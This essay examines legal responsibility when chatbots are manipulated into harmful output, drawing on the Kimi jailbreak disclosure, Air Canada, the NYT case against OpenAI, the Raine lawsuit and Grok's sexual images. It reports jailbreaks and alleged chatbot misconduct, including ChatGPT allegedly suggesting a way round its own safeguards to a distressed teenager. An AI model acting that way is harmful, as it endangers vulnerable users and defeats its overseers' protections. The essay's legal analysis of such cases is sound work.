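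Mindgard withheld the key technical details when it published a description of a jailbreak of Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Interia GeekWeek's *Złamano zabezpieczenia Moonshot AI. Modele Kimi zaczęły planować cyberataki i groźne działania* reports that Mindgard told Moonshot in late July 2026 and published the description in September. Moonshot replied that Kimi generally refused harmful requests in its own tests, and said it was analysing the findings. Mindgard had not established whether the model's answers about biological weapons would work in practice.

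When researchers withhold the details of an attack, others can't check their claim. A body like the proposed center could reproduce the attack in private and publish only the success rate.

Researchers who find a flaw in software usually give the company a deadline to repair it before they publish. Deadlines work less well for language models, because a repair may block only one wording of a trick, and a provider can't change copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A researcher can reasonably publish everything about a trick that produces rude verses once the deadline passes, but the working details of one that produces usable instructions for a weapon should stay private for as long as any widely used model remains vulnerable.

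## Who is responsible for manipulated output

Suppose a customer coaxes the parcel firm's chatbot into a racist verse about a driver and posts it online. The driver wants an apology and money. The customer asked for the verse, the firm put the chatbot on its website, and the provider trained a model that could write it. If the firm bought the chatbot ready-made, as Gap did from Sierra, a vendor also wrote the prompt and set up the filters.

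### The user, the operator, the vendor and the provider

The customer is the only one of the four who wanted the verse, which is a strong reason to hold him responsible. Making him pay might also deter others. But he may be anonymous or have no money, and stopping him leaves the chatbot open to the next person who tries the same trick. Some users who get harmful output deserve little or no blame, such as a tester who reports the flaw privately or someone in despair.

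The parcel firm chose to have a chatbot speak on its behalf, saves the wages of staff who would otherwise answer customers, and decides which records and payments the chatbot can reach. In its defence, it can't retrain a model it rents, and an update by the provider can suddenly undo its precautions.

A vendor usually knows more about chatbots than its clients do, and can fix a mistake for all of them at once. Sierra blamed a "bad actor" for what Gap's chatbot said, but also admitted misconfiguring the safeguards. A vendor can defend itself by saying that it built what the client ordered. The driver has no contract with the vendor and has probably never heard of it, so the vendor is more likely to end up reimbursing the parcel firm than paying the driver directly.

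Only the provider can change the underlying model for every product built on it. The large differences between products in the McGill audit suggest that some providers could do much more. But a provider can't know what each company forbids, such as jokes at one parcel firm and discounts at another. If it had to pay for everything users got its model to produce, it would probably make the model refuse far more legitimate requests.

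Several parties can be responsible at once, and it seems fairest to divide responsibility according to what each could control. If a parcel firm's chatbot invents a refund, the firm should be responsible, because it could have checked every offer with ordinary software. The model's provider bears more responsibility if the model writes racial abuse after a few lines of role-play, without anything added by the firm.

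### When the company could see the trick coming

The manipulation defence, that the product worked properly until somebody deliberately broke it, suits a new trick that took great effort. In that case the company is like a locksmith, whom few people blame for a burglary. The comparison doesn't fit a trick that the company had reason to expect. Users got the chatbot Tay to publish racist tweets in 2016, and OWASP's project leaders now tell developers to assume that someone will fool the model. A company that launches a chatbot today therefore has reason to expect such attempts, even if it may not foresee their wording.

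Foreseeability alone would be too strict a test, because some attack will eventually succeed against almost any system. American courts often weigh precautions with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people a year try to get abuse about drivers out of the chatbot, 10% succeed, and each success does £150 of harm to a driver. The expected loss is 200 × 0.1 × £150 = £3,000 a year. A filter that stops three quarters of the abuse would prevent £2,250 of this loss. The firm is negligent without the filter if it costs £800 a year, including the trouble it causes customers it wrongly blocks, but not if it costs £5,000. The customers' malice doesn't excuse the firm here,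 since it only makes the harm more likely.

A court may also ask whether someone else's deliberate act broke the link between the company's carelessness and the injury. It is less likely to find that it did when the missing precaution was meant to prevent that kind of act. For example, a storage company that leaves its gate unlocked would have difficulty arguing that only the thief is responsible for its customers' losses.

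The defence works much better against the trickster than against someone like the driver, who never opened the chat. Terms of service that forbid manipulation have the same limit, because they bind only the people who accepted them. They can also count against the company, since forbidding a use is evidence that the company expected it.

### Air Canada's chatbot and the one-dollar car

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a wrong answer that a chatbot gave without being tricked. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the trip, and Air Canada refused to pay.

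British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

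The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot was probably simpler than today's, since the conversation took place in the month ChatGPT was released. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. Under it, an operator can't deny responsibility for its chatbot's words merely because no employee wrote them. Manipulation matters more to the other half of the ruling, which required that the customer reasonably relied on the answer.

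Chris Bakke could not have met that requirement when he got a dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. A contract normally needs an offer that a reasonable person in the buyer's position would take seriously. Bakke had set the chatbot up to agree with him and knew that no dealer sells a new Tahoe for a dollar, so a court would almost certainly find that there was no sale. The chatbot's assurance that the offer was legally binding would not change that, because he had steered it into giving that assurance too.

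A less absurd price would make the case harder to decide. If the chatbot offered 15% off to a customer who just asked for a discount, the dealer would be in nearly the same position as Air Canada. If she got the 15% with a trick she had read about online, the price would look just as plausible, but she would know that the dealer had never meant to offer it. The dealer would need the transcript to show that she had used a trick.

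### The New York Times and the "hacked" chatbot

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build ChatGPT and related products. Exhibit J of its complaint contained more than 100 pages of answers that allegedly copied its journalism, many nearly word for word. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2024) quotes OpenAI as saying that this person needed tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug and used deceptive prompts.

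The Times's side answered that it was "simply using OpenAI's products to look for evidence" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles*). It later told the court that it had only needed to enter the first few words or sentences of an article (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts*, 2024).

Both accounts could be true, since short prompts may still need thousands of attempts. The prompts would help settle the dispute. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI was still asking the court to make the Times hand them over and to let OpenAI question the consultant who had worked on the exhibit.

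OpenAI now makes the argument mainly with statistics. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September, sets ordinary use against deliberate attempts by the experts on both sides:

| Test | Run by | Size | Text reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of real conversations | OpenAI's expert | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim passages |
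| Prompts about random articles | OpenAI's expert | 710 articles, over 68,000 answers | None |
| "Adversarial" prompts | OpenAI's expert | 19 articles, over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the articles' text on average |
| "Forced" reproduction | Three publishers' experts | Over 250 million prompts | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of articles, on average under 4.4% of each |

At the rate in the first row, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 copied passages. The longest copied passage that any expert found in real conversations was 43 words. If these figures are right, hardly anyone uses ChatGPT to read old newspaper articles for free.

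A filter that OpenAI added to block copied text might partly explain the low rate. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce 88 million conversations from before the filter existed. But the experts' opening reports identified only 68 alleged cases in 108 million conversations, according to PPC Land. The 108 million figure matches the two sets combined, so the filter alone probably doesn't explain the low rate.

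The experts' deliberate attempts help show what the model has stored. A clever prompt can't extract a long passage from a model that never learned it, so such a passage is still evidence of copying even if it took manipulation to produce. A small percentage can also be a lot of articles. The Times alone claims about 6.03 million, and if the 2.6% ceiling applied equally to each publisher, up to 157,000 of them would be partly recoverable. The manipulation argument helps OpenAI to show that the copying did little harm to the newspapers' business, but it doesn't help to show that no copying happened. OpenAI accepts that its training data included news articles, and argues that training on them is fair use, meaning copying that the law permits without a licence.

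The Times also tried to hold OpenAI responsible for copying by ChatGPT's users. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York let that claim go ahead in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025). He accepted as plausible that the companies knew, or had reason to know, what users were doing, partly because the Times had told them before it sued, according to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025). A judge assumes at that stage that the complaint is true, so the ruling was not a finding against OpenAI.

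The US Supreme Court then set a stricter standard, requiring intent, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a case about an internet provider. The Times dropped its claim against OpenAI, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) describes. In August Judge Stein also refused to let the Times add a new version of the claim against Microsoft. Under American copyright law, a company that merely foresees its users' copying now has a good defense against contributory infringement claims, though it still has to defend any copying of its own.

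The judge has not decided whether the Times manipulated ChatGPT. OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers have all asked him to rule on the main issues without a trial, and *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that they were still waiting. That ruling may not cover ChatGPT's answers because, according to PPC Land, the publishers are for now pressing their claims about output only against Microsoft. They say the output claims against OpenAI must wait until the court rules on their request to punish the company for allegedly withholding evidence.

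### The misuse defence in the Raine case

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him detailed instructions. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, quotes the company's response that Raine's own "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to his death. OpenAI pointed to its terms of service, which it says prohibit asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm. It also argued that he had got round the chatbot's safeguards.

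The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT itself suggested a way round its safeguards. If the family can prove that, OpenAI will find it very hard to describe what Raine did as a trick.

OpenAI's terms also make it harder for the company to argue in its answer that such use was unforeseeable. They forbid questions about self-harm, so the company has evidently thought about people asking them. However, defendants often list every possible defense and drop some later, and OpenAI needs only one to succeed.

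Raine allegedly got past the safeguards himself and was also the person harmed, and the manipulation defence is normally strongest in such cases. But he was a child in distress, and the safeguards exist above all for people in that state, so they need to work even when such a person tries to get past them. The defence should therefore count for much less here than against an adult testing the chatbot for fun.

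A court could accept the defence in part. OpenAI pleaded that misuse caused the death "in whole or in part", so a judge or jury could reduce the company's share of the blame. OpenAI also makes a separate argument about causation. According to Thubron, the company says Raine had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since the age of 11, that people had ignored his requests for help, and that medication had made him worse. This argument could succeed even if the misuse argument fails. The conversations are sealed, so outsiders can't check either side's account.

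No ruling on the misuse defence in the Raine case appears to have been published. In a related case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Lawsuits on behalf of each allege that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that on 13 April 2026 a federal judge let the son's case continue alongside the mother's in a state court. He reasoned that whether the chatbot contributed to her death is not necessarily the same issue as whether it contributed to his, but he did not decide whether OpenAI was to blame for either. OpenAI could argue that Soelberg misused ChatGPT, but not that his mother did, because her claim doesn't rest on any use of her own.

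California's courts have grouped the mother's case with a dozen similar cases, and Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more lawsuits on 16 October. So far, the claims in these cases are only allegations.

### European law and Canada's bill

The EU's AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. Companies that provide high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must assess and reduce the risks of such misuse as well as the risks of intended use. The EU has postponed this duty until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It would not cover an ordinary parcel chatbot, which would not count as high-risk.

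A different part of the Act already requires providers of the most powerful general models to test them against adversarial attack and reduce any serious risks they find. This doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation, but it makes it hard for these providers to claim they had no reason to expect attacks.

EU bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes them as a ban on "nudification" tools, so they apply to companies as well as the people who type the requests. They took effect eleven months after users had Grok make images undressing women and children, too late to apply to those images.

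A revised EU product liability directive covers compensation for damage caused by defective software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A company can't reduce what it owes because a third party also contributed to the damage, but the injured person's own fault can reduce it. An injured bystander's compensation would therefore not fall because someone else tricked the model, though an injured trickster's could. The directive covers death, injury and some losses of property and data, so it would not help a driver whose only complaint is a rude poem.

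The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026, and it creates no duties unless Parliament passes it and its provisions take effect. The bill was not yet law when Steel and colleagues published the McGill audit on 25 June, so the successful attacks in that audit aren't violations of Canadian law, even though the tests used the bill's categories of harm.

### What regulators have done about Grok

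The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to X since 2023, is the law that bears most directly on Grok's images. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, whoever posts the illegal material. In EUobserver's *Grok's illegal online content*, the law professor Guido Noto La Diega argues that a feature which "predictably sexualises minors" breaches this duty. On that reading, users' bad intentions do not excuse X, because they are part of the risk it should have assessed.

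In January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a report on those risks beforehand (Nairametrics, *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes*, 2026). The Commission also widened an older investigation to cover X's plan to use a system based on Grok to choose which posts users see.

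The decisions and amounts are easy to confuse, because the Commission had fined X a month earlier for something else:

| Action | Status | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's fine on X, December 2025 | Decided, for misleading blue checkmarks, poor information about advertising and obstacles to researchers | €120 million |
| Commission's investigation of Grok's images, January 2026 | No decision by 3 December 2026 | None so far, with a maximum of 6% of worldwide turnover |
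| Ofcom's investigation in Britain | Still under way in October 2026 | None so far |

In July 2026 the EU accepted X's proposed remedies for the breaches behind its €120 million fine, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). That decision settles nothing about Grok, and the Commission's new investigation may not produce a verdict on Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 either, because it centres on sexual images.

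Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports under the Act and found that none mentioned Grok as a possible risk, although Grok was either part of X or closely connected to it. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area", yet classed its spread as low-risk. If her account is right, X knew that people would try to defeat its protections but left the tool that made the images out of its reports, and it would have great difficulty arguing that it could not have foreseen the abuse. Her full study was still unpublished when she wrote, and the Commission may read the reports differently.

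Other claims are less well established. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and lawsuits alleging that xAI trained the model on child abuse images and failed to build standard safeguards. She also links to a *Le Monde* report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. She mentions no court ruling that upholds these accusations.

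xAI's own statements also need separating from findings. No regulator has published a check of its explanation of the antisemitic posts. X's warning that users who make illegal images will face consequences is a statement of company policy, and it doesn't limit what the company itself may owe.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban when it had not finished enforcing its existing law. The ban has the advantage of addressing the tools directly, whereas the Digital Services Act reaches Grok mainly through X's duties as a platform. But a company deciding how much to spend on safeguards will look at what happens to those that spent too little, and almost a year after the images appeared, the Commission had not decided whether X broke the law.
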